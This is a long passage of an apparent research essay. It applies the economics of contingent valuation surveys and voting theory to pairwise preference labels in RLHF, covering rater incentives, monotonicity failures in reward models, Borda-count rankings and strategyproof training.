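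Answers were no more random when they had a 20% chance of counting than when they were certain to count. They would have been more random if people put in less effort as their influence shrinks. Carson and colleagues point out that the task was easy, and they doubt that the result would hold in surveys that leave respondents to fill in missing details without motivating them to try. Reading and comparing two long answers from a language model takes more work than deciding whether a souvenir is worth $10, so labelers' effort might drop sooner as their influence shrinks.

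### A test that came out the other way

Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor had already tested the same prediction in *Does Realism Matter in Contingent Valuation Surveys?* (1998), and it failed in their experiment. Answers changed with the probability that the vote would be binding, and people were more likely to vote yes when it might not be.

Carson and colleagues attribute the conflict to the good being voted on. Cummings and Taylor recruited groups in Atlanta to vote on paying for booklets that would inform poor people in New Mexico about an environmental hazard. Participants may have thought another group would pay for the booklets if theirs did not, or that strong support would lead someone to start a fundraising drive in Atlanta. A yes vote would then help bring about a second outcome that cost the voter nothing, as it did in the groups with free stubs. In that case, support should fall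 as the vote becomes more likely to be binding.

This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. Carson and colleagues base it only on the resemblance between the two sets of results and offer no evidence of what the Atlanta participants believed.

The deontological motives that Chen and Schonger describe would explain equally well why support falls as the chance of binding rises, because standing up for poor families costs little when the vote probably won't bind. Hardly anyone feels morally obliged to vote for a baseball souvenir, so this explanation also fits the flat result in Tucson. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need a charitable good that participants know its recipients can't get any other way. The distinction matters for pairwise labels because a rater who votes on how a model ought to behave may be thinking more like a supporter of a cause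 than like a buyer.

### Constant answers and correct answers

Even if the share of people voting yes were the same at every probability that the vote would bind, this would not prove that they voted truthfully, because only the voters knew what a stub was worth to them. The share would also stay the same if a tenth of them misunderstood the rules at every probability.

Experimenters can get around this by telling each participant how much cash they will receive if the proposal passes. The experimenter then knows which vote is correct. Carson and Groves review several such studies and find that mistakes are common. In a 2001 experiment by Laura Taylor and others, many individuals voted against their own interest in a binding referendum, although the vote totals were about what truthful voting would produce. In Philippe Polomé's 2003 experiment, about half of the participants answered truthfully,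 while 41% understated their value and 12% overstated it. Christian Vossler and Michael McKee found in 2006 that the rate of mistakes depended on the question format. They also found that asking people how certain they were made them seem uncertain even when there was nothing to be uncertain about.

Carson and Groves acknowledge that their theory leaves out such mistakes. It identifies the answer that serves a respondent best, but the respondent can still fail to recognize it. More complicated rules for deciding the outcome generally led to more mistakes.

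### The dispute over "hypothetical bias"

Many economists would call the 60% in the hypothetical vote a case of hypothetical bias, the tendency to say yes more readily when no money will change hands. They had plenty of earlier evidence. Cummings, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström reported in 1995 that surveys overstated how many people would buy various private goods for real money. In 1997, Cummings and others rejected the idea that real and hypothetical referendums produce comparable results, and Patricia Champ and her colleagues found that people said they would donate more than they actually gave.

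Cummings and Harrison set out the theoretical objection in 1994. They argued that economic theories of markets and votes concern people who make real commitments, that no theory covered imagined ones, and that no compelling evidence showed people behave the same way in both situations. They concluded that nobody could say with confidence what the values from surveys about imagined commitments mean. Some critics dismiss these surveys altogether, while others scale the estimates down or add a "cheap talk" script, which warns respondents about the problem before they answer.

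Carson and Groves accept that hypothetical questions get different answers, but they argue that this finding doesn't apply to most surveys. In the experiments, "hypothetical" means that the answer cannot influence anything, whereas a government that pays for a survey usually intends to use it. Carson and Groves call such comparisons "completely useless" for learning about consequential questions. In their view, the 1995 experiment is uninformative however its participants understood it. Economic theory makes no prediction if participants believed that their answers had no influence. If they ignored that instruction and thought a yes might lead to a later offer to buy, theory predicts the excess of yes answers that the experimenters observed.

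Their argument about donations is the most persuasive. Suppose 60% of people say they would give to a fund, but only 20% do. Researchers usually measure hypothetical bias as the 40-point gap, taking actual donations as the truth. But the incentives in voluntary fundraising make the survey figure too high and the donation figure too low. The share of people who think the cause is worth the money lies between the two, so the 40-point gap doesn't measure the error in either number.

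Carson and Groves also cite evidence that surveys perform well. In a large comparison that Carson and others published in 1996, survey values were on average slightly lower than values inferred from behaviour, such as what people spend on travel to a lake. The few direct comparisons between surveys and actual referendums show close agreement, and polls taken shortly before an election usually predict the result well. But the polls are an awkward example for their theory, because most respondents apparently answer truthfully. Under the theory, they have little reason to do so, since their answers to a pollster don't count as votes.

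Carson and Groves are equally critical of cheap talk scripts. One version tells respondents that other people say yes in surveys but would vote no in a real vote. A sensible respondent may conclude that the good disappointed people or that some of them managed to avoid paying. The script then changes what the respondent thinks is on offer. A milder version asks people to check that they could afford the payment. They think this may reduce careless answers but pushes estimates down, because it emphasizes the cost and not the benefits.

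Carson and Groves and their critics agree that answers can change when they have no influence, but disagree about whether ordinary surveys resemble that situation. Carson and Groves find it implausible that anyone would pay for a survey and then ignore it, but incentives depend on what respondents believe the sponsor will do. Critics can also point out that the theory makes no prediction when answers have no influence, while experiments under that condition have repeatedly produced too many yes answers. Carson and colleagues suspect that the direction of the change depends on context. If so, something other than the incentives in their theory must explain it.

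### Votes on tree planting in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues measured these beliefs. In 2009 they recruited 220 volunteers in Quebec City, mostly through university mailing lists, and asked each to vote on 12 tree-planting projects. Each project would plant one or three rows of trees along 300 to 1,000 metres of a stream or road, and would cost the voter between C$10 and C$75. The volunteers all knew that a government agency would see the results.

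The first group, of 58 people, voted under the die procedure described earlier. In the second group, of 55, each yes vote put a chip in the project's colour into a bag, each no vote put in a black chip, and one draw decided the outcome. The probabilities were the same as in the first group, but because all the votes went into one bag, it was harder for participants to see that their votes on different projects did not interact. The third group, of 52, were told that their votes would help decide which project went ahead, but not how. The fourth group, of 55, answered an ordinary survey, in which their votes could not directly cause a project to go ahead or make any money due.

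The three groups with real payments did not differ significantly in how they valued the projects (p = 0.45). The survey group gave higher values. For a windbreak 600 metres long and three rows wide, the estimate was C$45.05 in the first group and C$59.63 in the survey group, which is 32% higher.

After the votes, participants rated how strongly they believed that public authorities would take their choices into account. In the survey group, 25 of the 55 chose "weakly" or less. When Vossler and colleagues removed these people, the values of the remaining 30 no longer differed significantly from those of any group with real payments (p-values of 0.13 to 0.30). With so few people left, that test could easily miss a moderate difference. Better evidence that this belief mattered comes from within the survey group, where the extra amount people would pay for a longer row of trees fell as their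 belief in their own influence rose. In the groups with real payments, this belief made no detectable difference.

In theory, the dividing line is zero influence, but only one person in the survey group chose "not at all". The excess also came from people who thought they had a weak influence. Vossler and colleagues note that their result is less clear-cut than those of earlier studies. They also suggest that the survey may have weakened incentives because it did not specify whether any later policy would come with a compulsory payment.

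Hiding the decision rule had less effect than theory might suggest. In the third group, 13 of the 52 participants said they had considered how others might vote, compared with 7 in each of the first two groups and one in the survey group. Few said this had changed more than two of their votes, and removing them did not alter the main results. Vossler and colleagues speculate that people know too little about an opaque process to see how lying could benefit them. But the random variation in votes was about 50% larger in the third group than in the first, and about 70% larger in the group with the poker chips. Uncertainty about how votes count may therefore add more noise than bias to the votes.

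Beliefs about influence can also reflect other differences between people. Someone who trusts the government may both expect it to listen and be happier to pay for its projects. To address this, Herriges, Kling and colleagues (2010), in *What Are the Consequences of Consequentiality?*, told a random subset of respondents to a survey about Iowa lakes that their answers would affect policy. People who thought the survey had at least some influence gave similar values, while those who thought it had none gave different ones, a pattern economists call a knife-edge result. A 2014 survey found a knife-edge when respondents chose among several options, but not when they chose between two. The direction of the difference also varies. In a 2013 field study by Vossler and Sharon Watson, people who thought their answers had no influence were willing to pay less than others, the opposite of what happened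 in Tucson and Quebec.

### One question or four

Raters usually label many pairs, and earlier questions can affect later answers. *A comparison of responses to single and repeated discrete choice questions* (McNair, Bennett and Hensher, 2010) tested this with a survey on putting overhead electricity and telephone wires underground. Some respondents answered one question, a choice between the existing wires and one alternative. Others answered four such questions in a row.

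People who answered four questions were willing to pay less on average than people who answered only one, but the two groups' first answers did not differ significantly. The difference arose in later questions, where the costs respondents had already seen influenced their answers. This agrees with the theoretical point that a truthful answer to one binary question doesn't guarantee truthful answers to several.

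McNair and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Respondents may have been mildly strategic and rejected a project because they had seen a similar one for less. They may have judged each price as good or bad compared with earlier ones. Or they may have been unsure what buried wires were worth to them and used the costs in the survey as a clue. Only the first explanation requires respondents to believe that their answers count, so improving the incentives could not remove the other two effects.

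### Telling people that their choices will train an AI

The experiments described so far concern votes on goods that somebody has to pay for. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) instead had people play the ultimatum game and told some of them that their choices would train an AI system. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should therefore accept any offer above zero, but many people reject offers they consider unfair.

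The participants responded to offers from other people or from an AI. Some learned that their responses would train an AI to make proposals, while others heard nothing about training. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. Participants who thought they were training an AI held out for a fair share more often, even when it cost them money.

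In an ordinary ultimatum game, a player who rejects an offer of $2 out of $10 loses $2 and punishes one stingy proposer. If the rejection also trains an AI, it may lead the AI to make fairer offers in future. The choice then affects a second outcome, which breaks the take-it-or-leave-it condition, so an analyst who used it to infer the smallest offer the player would normally accept would get the wrong answer.

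However, the trainers may have answered honestly, by reporting how they thought an AI should divide money. In Coyne's terms, they may have moved from reporting their own taste to exercising authority over how the system should behave. Whether this makes the data better or worse depends on whether the developer wanted to learn the trainers' taste or their views on how the system should behave.

People may change their behaviour out of self-interest, since those who expect to face the AI later gain if it makes fair offers. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, an earlier paper by Treiman and colleagues, examined whether people still change their behaviour when the training brings them no benefit. Their *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) describes three more ultimatum game experiments on whether trainers follow intuition and social norms or deliberate about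 their own gain.

Participants in the 2024 experiments also kept holding out for fair offers after the experimenters told them that their decisions would no longer train the AI. If only incentives mattered, their behaviour should have returned to normal, because they then had the same incentives as people who had never heard about training. Habit is one possible explanation, and it would mean that a developer cannot restore a rater's ordinary behaviour just by announcing that some labels won't be used.

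Rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game costs the player money, while a rater usually loses nothing by picking one output over the other. An experimenter could test the effect on labels directly by showing the same pairs of outputs to two randomly assigned groups, telling one that its choices will train the model and the other that nobody will use them. The Tucson results suggest that the second group would choose more randomly, and the bargaining results suggest that the first would lean towards the answers they think a model ought to give, even when they would rather receive the other one.

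## Which conditions hold when labels train a reward model

A pairwise label has only two possible answers, which is the easiest requirement of the single binary choice to meet. The harder ones concern what happens after the click. The rater must believe that the label counts and care about the result, an extra vote for an output must never hurt that output, the result must apply to everyone, and the click must not affect anything else. How far labels meet these conditions depends partly on who supplies them:

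| Condition | Paid annotators | Volunteers on comparison sites | Product users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater believes the label counts and cares about the result | Good reason to believe it, but they may never use the model | Plausible for the public ranking, less clear for training | Plausible, though the screen doesn't explain the use |
| An extra vote never hurts the chosen output | Holds against the rejected output, can fail against other outputs | Same | Same |
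| The outcome binds everyone | Not if they don't use the model | Partly, since they can pick another model | Mostly, while they keep using the product |
| The label affects nothing else | Fails: the reward model generalises, and buyers check answers | Fails: the reward model generalises, and the vote also moves a ranking | Fails: the reward model generalises |

### Belief that the label counts

Annotators have good reason to believe that somebody will use their labels. Carson and Groves argue that nobody pays for a survey only to ignore it, and the argument is even stronger for a $500,000 data contract. But annotators may not care about the result. An annotator who will never use the finished model is like a non-smoker whom a tobacco company asks about a new cigarette. The annotator may care a great deal about getting the next batch of work, but that is a different outcome from the one the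 label is supposed to determine.

Volunteers can see one effect of their votes, because the site publishes a ranking. Any effect on a future model is several steps away, and it isn't clear how many volunteers think about it. Product users have a reason to want a better model if they plan to keep using the product, but they can't tell from the screen whether their choice will be used to train one.

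Companies could measure these beliefs cheaply by asking users, after a comparison, how strongly they believe that anyone will take their choice into account, which is the question used in the Quebec tree-planting experiment.

Raters' preferences can also depend on their beliefs about the model itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which a single video meant to shape people's beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities significantly shifted their stated preferences. It recommends that developers tell raters about an agent's known limitations or show them how it currently behaves. A rater who overestimates the agent may give a truthful answer based on a mistaken belief about what it can do, just as a voter who expects a $10 tax to double may answer truthfully about a $20 tax.

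### Influence that rises with votes

Weak monotonicity, applied to labels, means that a vote for an output never makes the model less likely to produce it. This holds for the simplest Bradley-Terry model, which gives every output a separate score. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) proves that in this case a win can't lower the winner's score. But such a model gives a score of zero to any output that nobody has compared. A reward model has to score new outputs, so it represents each output as a set of numerical features and learns a weight for each feature.

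The guarantee can then fail, as a small example from the same paper shows. Output *a* has features (1, 0), *b* has (2, 0) and *c* has (0, 1), and all three start with a score of 0. A rater picks *a* over *b*. The two differ only in that *b* has more of the first feature, so training lowers the weight on that feature, say from 0 to −0.05. Now *a* scores −0.05, *b* scores −0.10 and *c* still scores 0. The vote for *a* has put it ahead of *b* but behind *c*, which the rater never saw.

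The gain against *b* reflects a general result. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions, adding a label with a very small weight never narrows the gap between the chosen output and the rejected one. This would be enough if a developer used the label only to decide between those two outputs. But a language model can give many other answers to the same prompt, and the chosen output competes with all of them.

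Bareilles and colleagues also looked for the problem in practice, using six of Meta's Llama language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains them on pairwise labels without a separate reward model. After individual training steps, the score of the chosen response sometimes fell, and the score of the rejected response sometimes rose.

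Under some training formulas, a vote for an output can reduce its lead over the other output. Identity preference optimization, an alternative to the Bradley-Terry formula, moves the gap between the two outputs' scores towards a fixed value of 1. If the gap is already 1.5, another vote for the higher-scoring output narrows it, so a rater who wants that output to stay well ahead should not cast that vote.

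Both papers warn that such effects could lead raters to misreport, but neither tests whether raters do. Fageot and colleagues propose a class of models that generalise and still keep the guarantee, for example by sorting outputs into categories that don't overlap. Their proof covers scores that are a weighted sum of fixed features, but not scores from a neural network that also changes its features as it trains.

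### An outcome that binds everyone

Raters pay nothing when the output they prefer wins, so the closest case in the theory is the choice between two monuments. That choice needs no payment because every resident gets whichever monument is chosen.

Product users are the most similar to those residents, because when a company replaces its model, everyone who stays with the product gets the new one. They are less similar if the company keeps the old version available or if they can easily switch to a competitor. In those cases, a label favoring an unfamiliar style helps add an option that the rater can ignore, and according to the theory, people are too generous towards such options.

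Volunteers can usually switch to whichever model they like best, so a bad result affects them little. It doesn't affect annotators who don't use the model. This alone gives them no reason to lie about the outputs, but it removes the theory's reason for telling the truth.

### No influence on other outcomes

An annotator's answers can affect future work as well as the model when buyers screen for agreement, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

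The larger problem, which affects every kind of rater, is that a label on one pair of outputs also changes the scores of many others, on different prompts. A rater can't endorse the better output in a pair without causing those other changes, whereas a vote on a park decides only whether to build that park.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose outputs differ only in accuracy and length, and the rater's utility is 3 × accuracy − 1 × length. In one pair, one output is one unit more accurate and two units longer than the other. It is worth 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1 more to the rater, so a truthful rater labels it as preferred.

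The reward model starts with a weight of zero on both features and therefore gives each output a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. One training step multiplies the difference between the outputs by the remaining 50% and by a learning rate of 0.1:

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times (1, 2) = (0.05,\ 0.10)$$

The reward model now gives length a positive weight, twice the weight of accuracy, although this rater dislikes length. Whether that hurts the rater depends on the outputs among which the deployed model chooses. If the differences in accuracy and length are uncorrelated across those pairs, the rater's gain from the truthful label is, up to a positive factor,

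$$3 \times 0.05 \times V_{\text{accuracy}} - 1 \times 0.10 \times V_{\text{length}}$$

where *V* is the variance of each difference. Variance matters because when outputs differ greatly in length, length decides more of the choices, and each of those choices adds more of it.

If accuracy and length both have variance 1, the rater gains 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 from the truthful label, so telling the truth is better. If length has four times the variance of accuracy, the truthful label changes the rater's payoff by 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25. Picking the shorter output would reverse the training step and gain the rater 0.25, so lying is better. This is true whenever the variance of length is more than 1.5 times that of accuracy.

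A rater may choose the longer of two outputs for its accuracy and despite its length, but the label doesn't record that reason. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that preference labels show which response people prefer but not why, so a reward model can reproduce unwanted tendencies without anyone seeing where they came from.

Some training procedures avoid this loss. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider raters whose utility is a weighted sum of features, as in the illustration. They prove that truthful labels are optimal if training pairs and deployed pairs come from the same distribution, training continues until the fit has converged, and raters always pick the output they prefer. Under these conditions, a label affects the rater's welfare in proportion to the difference in utility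 between the two outputs it compares, so a truthful label can only help. If choices are partly random, a rater can gain by exaggerating.

With the numbers above, a converged fit would also include many other pairs that differ greatly in length, so the truthful label would move the length weight only a quarter as far, by 0.025 when the accuracy weight moves by 0.05. The rater would gain 0.15 − 4 × 0.025 = 0.05. But if the training pairs varied equally in both features and only the deployed pairs varied more in length, the accuracy weight would again move by 0.05 and the length weight by 0.10, and the rater would again lose 0.25.

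Developers can't easily avoid such a mismatch, because training is meant to change the outputs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a procedure in which the system draws several candidate answers from the original model and returns the one with the highest reward. Even a small positive weight on length then favours long answers at every prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and others in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight tendency towards longer answers in the labels. This supports the mechanism in the illustration, but it doesn't show that the raters were worse off, since some may have wanted longer answers.

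Developers can block some side effects directly. *From Constitutions to Control* describes a reward model built from a rubric, a list of named behaviours, each with a weight. The researchers fitted the weights to labels that Gemma, one of Google's language models, produced while following the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a second version in which undesirable behaviours could not have a positive weight. In the illustration, this rule would keep the weight on length at zero, and the truthful label would be worth 0.15 to the rater however much length varied.

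The rule requires the developer to know whether each feature should raise or lower the reward, but no single direction is correct for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that made reward depend less on length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. It also argues that suppressing the effect of length can redirect training towards related features, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence.

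The theory no longer guarantees that truth is the rater's best answer, but few raters could work out which lie would serve them better. To profit from a lie in the illustration, the rater would have to know how the deployed outputs vary and how far training had progressed.

### The cost of reading

Suppose all four conditions hold and a rater has already read both outputs. Clicking the better one takes no longer than clicking the worse one, so even a tiny influence on the result makes clicking truthfully the rater's best choice.

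A rater who has already read the outputs may lose nothing by labeling them truthfully, but has little incentive to read them in the first place. If a label has a one-in-a-million influence on something worth $100 to the rater, that influence is worth $0.0001. A minute of reading costs $0.25 at a wage of $15 an hour, which is 2,500 times as much. Tossing a coin instead would still earn half of the $0.0001 on average, because it picks the right output half the time. Economists use the term rational ignorance for the same choice in elections, where learning about the candidates takes more effort than a single vote is worth to the voter.

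*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labelers, and notes that the way developers collect feedback determines how much labelers give up by being truthful. Strategic and inattentive labelers need different remedies, because removing a conflict of interest may stop a strategic labeler from lying but doesn't give an inattentive one a reason to read the responses.

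What people give up to read carefully depends on their situation. An annotator on a flat fee per task gives up other paid tasks, while one on an hourly wage gives up nothing unless the buyer also counts completed tasks. Product users usually read at least one answer because they need it, so comparing two mostly adds the time it takes to read the second. Some volunteers presumably enjoy comparing models. These motives can produce careful labels even when influence is worth nothing, but they are unrelated to how much a label matters for training. A user will read two answers about a medicine closely and may skim two answers to an idle question, regardless of which comparison the developer needs more.

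Raters who skim may go by what they can see in a few seconds, such as length, headings and a confident tone, rather than choose at random. Checking accuracy can take many minutes. Random labels only shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores, but labels based on quick impressions push the model towards whatever is easy to see. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews evidence that length sways human judgments, which fits this explanation but fits a real preference for detail equally well. Raters who skim still report the impression they have, so an incentive for honest reporting alone wouldn't change their labels.

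### What is lost without a price

Valuation surveys vary the price of a good to measure how strongly people want it. A pairwise label has no price and records only which of two outputs the labeler preferred, so strength of preference has to be inferred from choice rates when fitting the Bradley-Terry model.

Choice rates can be a poor guide to how much better one output is than another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the better output in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. They add that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair, so the choice rate can't be observed. The reward model has to estimate it from other pairs.

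Pairwise labels don't record how much better one response is than another, which matters when a developer has to trade one improvement against another. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B is better on two other prompts by 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is far more valuable. They prove that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always find the preferred model, however many labels it has. Training often makes such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average fit improved, but 27% of the examples ended up with a worse fit than at the start.

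Noise creates a second difficulty because, as Carson and Groves point out, models of choice estimate the strength of a preference only relative to the amount of randomness in people's answers. A score gap of 0.85 can therefore come from a mild preference that raters report consistently or a strong one that they report carelessly.

Noisier answers shrink a survey's fitted weights by the same proportion, so dividing by the weight on price cancels the effect. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for an extra row of trees and −0.2 for each extra dollar of cost, so the row is worth 0.6/0.2 = $3. If noisier answers halved both weights, the row would still be worth 0.3/0.1 = $3. A reward model has no weight on money to divide by. If raters labelled poems carefully and legal answers carelessly, the score gaps would be smaller for legal answers, even if the raters cared equally about both.

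Disagreement between raters causes further trouble. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally common types of reader who value summaries as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average value. But if each type chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, and training on these labels favours it. Each strong preference counts as little more than one vote, so type C's weak preference decides the result. Shirali and colleagues show that, given enough data, DPO ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is their average win rate against the alternatives in the dataset. They say similar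 results apply to RLHF.

The ranking then depends on which alternatives the developer included. In another of their examples, two equally common types of user disagree about two leading responses, and a third response makes up a small part of the data. Raising its share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the two leaders, although no user's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the average strength of preference from anonymous pairwise labels. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because they don't record which choices came from the same person or type of person.

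As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The labelers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between the responses. For example, the value was high (6.34) for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper explanation of data structures, and low (0.13) for replacing one accurate explanation of the term "nuclear family" with another. The values clustered more tightly around the centre than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and had thinner tails.

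A model trained on these sums predicted labelers' valuations of new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. That comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of number it had to predict. Better evidence comes from Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark based on preferences, where training on the sums also improved results.

Labelers only stated these sums, however, and did not have to pay them. Someone who wants to push the model in one direction can therefore name a high figure for free. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's figures by their spread, so that multiplying every sum by ten has no effect. A labeler could still inflate only the sums for changes they especially want. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that an ideal procedure would collect the money.

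## Formal results on raters who misreport to steer a model

A rater who wants a model to give answer A can sometimes help A by mislabelling a comparison between B and C. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when a developer pools everyone's labels and fits one Bradley-Terry score to each output, the scores rank the outputs by Borda count, or average win rate. Shirali and colleagues found the same for DPO. A false label for C over B lowers B's count, so A may overtake B without winning any more comparisons.

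### Why the fit ranks outputs by Borda count

At the best fit, no small change in any score makes the recorded labels more probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write this condition for an output *y* as

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(z))}}\right]$$

where *z* is a randomly drawn opponent. The left side is the share of comparisons that *y* won, and the right side is the share that the fitted model predicts. The right side grows with the score *r*(*y*), and the function is the same for every output, so the output with the higher Borda count must also have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back through Bradley and Terry to the mathematician Zermelo, so it is much older than RLHF.

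The theorem assumes that the developer has enough labels to know every pair's win rate, and that the model can score each output independently of similar outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues also assume that every pair comes up equally often. Halpern and colleagues drop that condition by weighting each opponent by how often it appears. Real reward models are trained on few of the possible pairs and generalise across outputs, so their rankings can differ from the Borda count.

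In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count. Outputs lay on a line from 0 to 1, and all raters valued an output below 0.8 at its position. Above 0.8, half the raters valued an output at twice its position and the other half valued it at zero. The average value rises along the whole line, but the Borda count drops sharply at 0.8, so an output at 0.9 has the same count as one at 0.4.

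### One false label

Suppose six raters each label all three pairs of the outputs A, B and C. Four of them rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by 4 to 2, and B beats C by 6 to 0. Then one of A's four supporters falsely labels C over B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, all labels honest | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Wins after the false label | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Fitted score, all labels honest | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |
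| Fitted score after the false label | 1.22 | 0.98 | 0 |

With honest labels, A and B tie, even though two thirds of the raters prefer A to B. The false label puts A ahead. B's two supporters cannot retaliate, because they already label both other outputs over A. The lie is also safe for A's supporters, because C would have only 6 wins even if all four of them told it.

Every question in this example was binary, and each rater answered each question once. But the procedure chose among three outputs, which is enough for the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to apply. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention the incentive to misreport only briefly, citing a 1998 paper by Michael Dummett on the Borda count.

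Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that, in practice, each pair usually gets one label from one person. They prove that if every pair has exactly one label and some output wins all its comparisons, the fitted reward model ranks that output first. This makes the model more faithful to the recorded labels, but raters can still gain by lying. Suppose a supporter of B has labelled B over A, and a supporter of A has labelled A over C. Another supporter of A, who values A at 10, B at 4 and C at 0, is about to compare B with C. If she honestly labels B over C, B wins, which is worth 4 to her. If she labels C over B, each output has one win and all three scores are equal. A random pick from the three is worth 4.67 to her on average, so she does better by lying.

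Some developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the six-rater example, the lie then fails because B still beats C by 5 to 1. But the rule chooses among three options without a dictator, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that a rater can gain by lying in some other case.

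### How the model turns scores into answers

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that truthful labels are optimal when raters always pick the output they prefer and training pairs resemble deployed ones. The six-rater example reaches a different conclusion because it assumes that the developer wants the single output with the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume instead that the deployed model is given two outputs at a time and picks each with its fitted Bradley-Terry probability.

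Under that assumption, and with all three pairs equally common, the model's chance of answering A is A's share of all 18 wins. The false label leaves A's share at 8/18 and moves 1/18 from B to C. The rater who lied gets her least favourite answer more often and gains nothing.

RLHF usually does something in between. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of training as

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

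where π_base(*y*) is the original model's probability of giving output *y*, and *β* sets how strongly training favours high scores. The table below applies this formula to the six raters, assuming that the original model gives A, B and C equally often and that the lying rater values them at 10, 4 and 0.

| How the model answers | Chances of A, B, C with honest labels | After the false label | Change in the liar's payoff |
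|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a random pair and picks by fitted probability | 44%, 44%, 11% | 44%, 39%, 17% | −0.22 |
| Formula above, *β* = 1 | 45%, 45%, 9% | 48%, 38%, 14% | −0.04 |
| Formula above, *β* = 10 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 92%, 8%, 0% | +2.52 |
| Always gives the top-scoring output | 50%, 50%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% | +3.00 |

In this example, the same lie leaves the rater slightly worse off if the developer optimises weakly and much better off if the developer optimises strongly. A rater would have to know *β* to tell which case applies, and developers don't show it to raters during labelling.

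### How much harm one rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how far a single strategic rater can push a model. Each of *k* raters labels *n* assigned pairs of outputs. A rater's utility for an output is a weighted sum of the output's features. An honest rater's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the rater's own weights *θ*, while a dishonest rater picks other weights and labels every pair as a person with those weights would.

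A training method is strategyproof if, for every rater *i*, whatever labels the others supply and whatever false weights the rater considers,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true } \theta_i}\left[J_i(\hat{\pi})\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{false } \theta_i}\left[J_i(\hat{\pi})\right]$$

where *J* is the rater's utility from the trained model. The expectation is there because labels are partly random.

This definition compares whole patterns of labelling. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose it because a noisy rater sometimes accidentally clicks the output she likes less, and a definition based on single labels could not distinguish correcting that mistake from lying.

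They then show that existing methods fail the test. One, from 2024, fits each rater's weights separately and picks the output with the highest total utility. In the example below (feature names added), one output has 0.5 units each of detail and warmth, and the other has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth.

| | Balanced output | Detailed output |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, who values only detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
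| Rater 2, who values only warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1's false report, claiming to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth, which gets her the detailed output and raises her utility from 0.5 to 0.75. Rater 2 gets zero utility. A similar example shows that raters can also manipulate a method designed to protect whichever rater is worst off, because a rater who claims to be badly off gets more protection.

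A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten raters value only feature 1, at 0.1 per unit, and an eleventh values only feature 2, at 1 per unit. Output A has just under 10 units of feature 1. Output B has 0.1 units of feature 2 and about 10 units of feature 3, which nobody values. A is therefore worth about 10 to the group, and B is worth 0.1. If the eleventh rater claims to value feature 3 at 1 per unit, B's reported total slightly exceeds A's, so B is chosen. The liar gains 0.1, while the other ten get nothing instead of a combined value of about 10.

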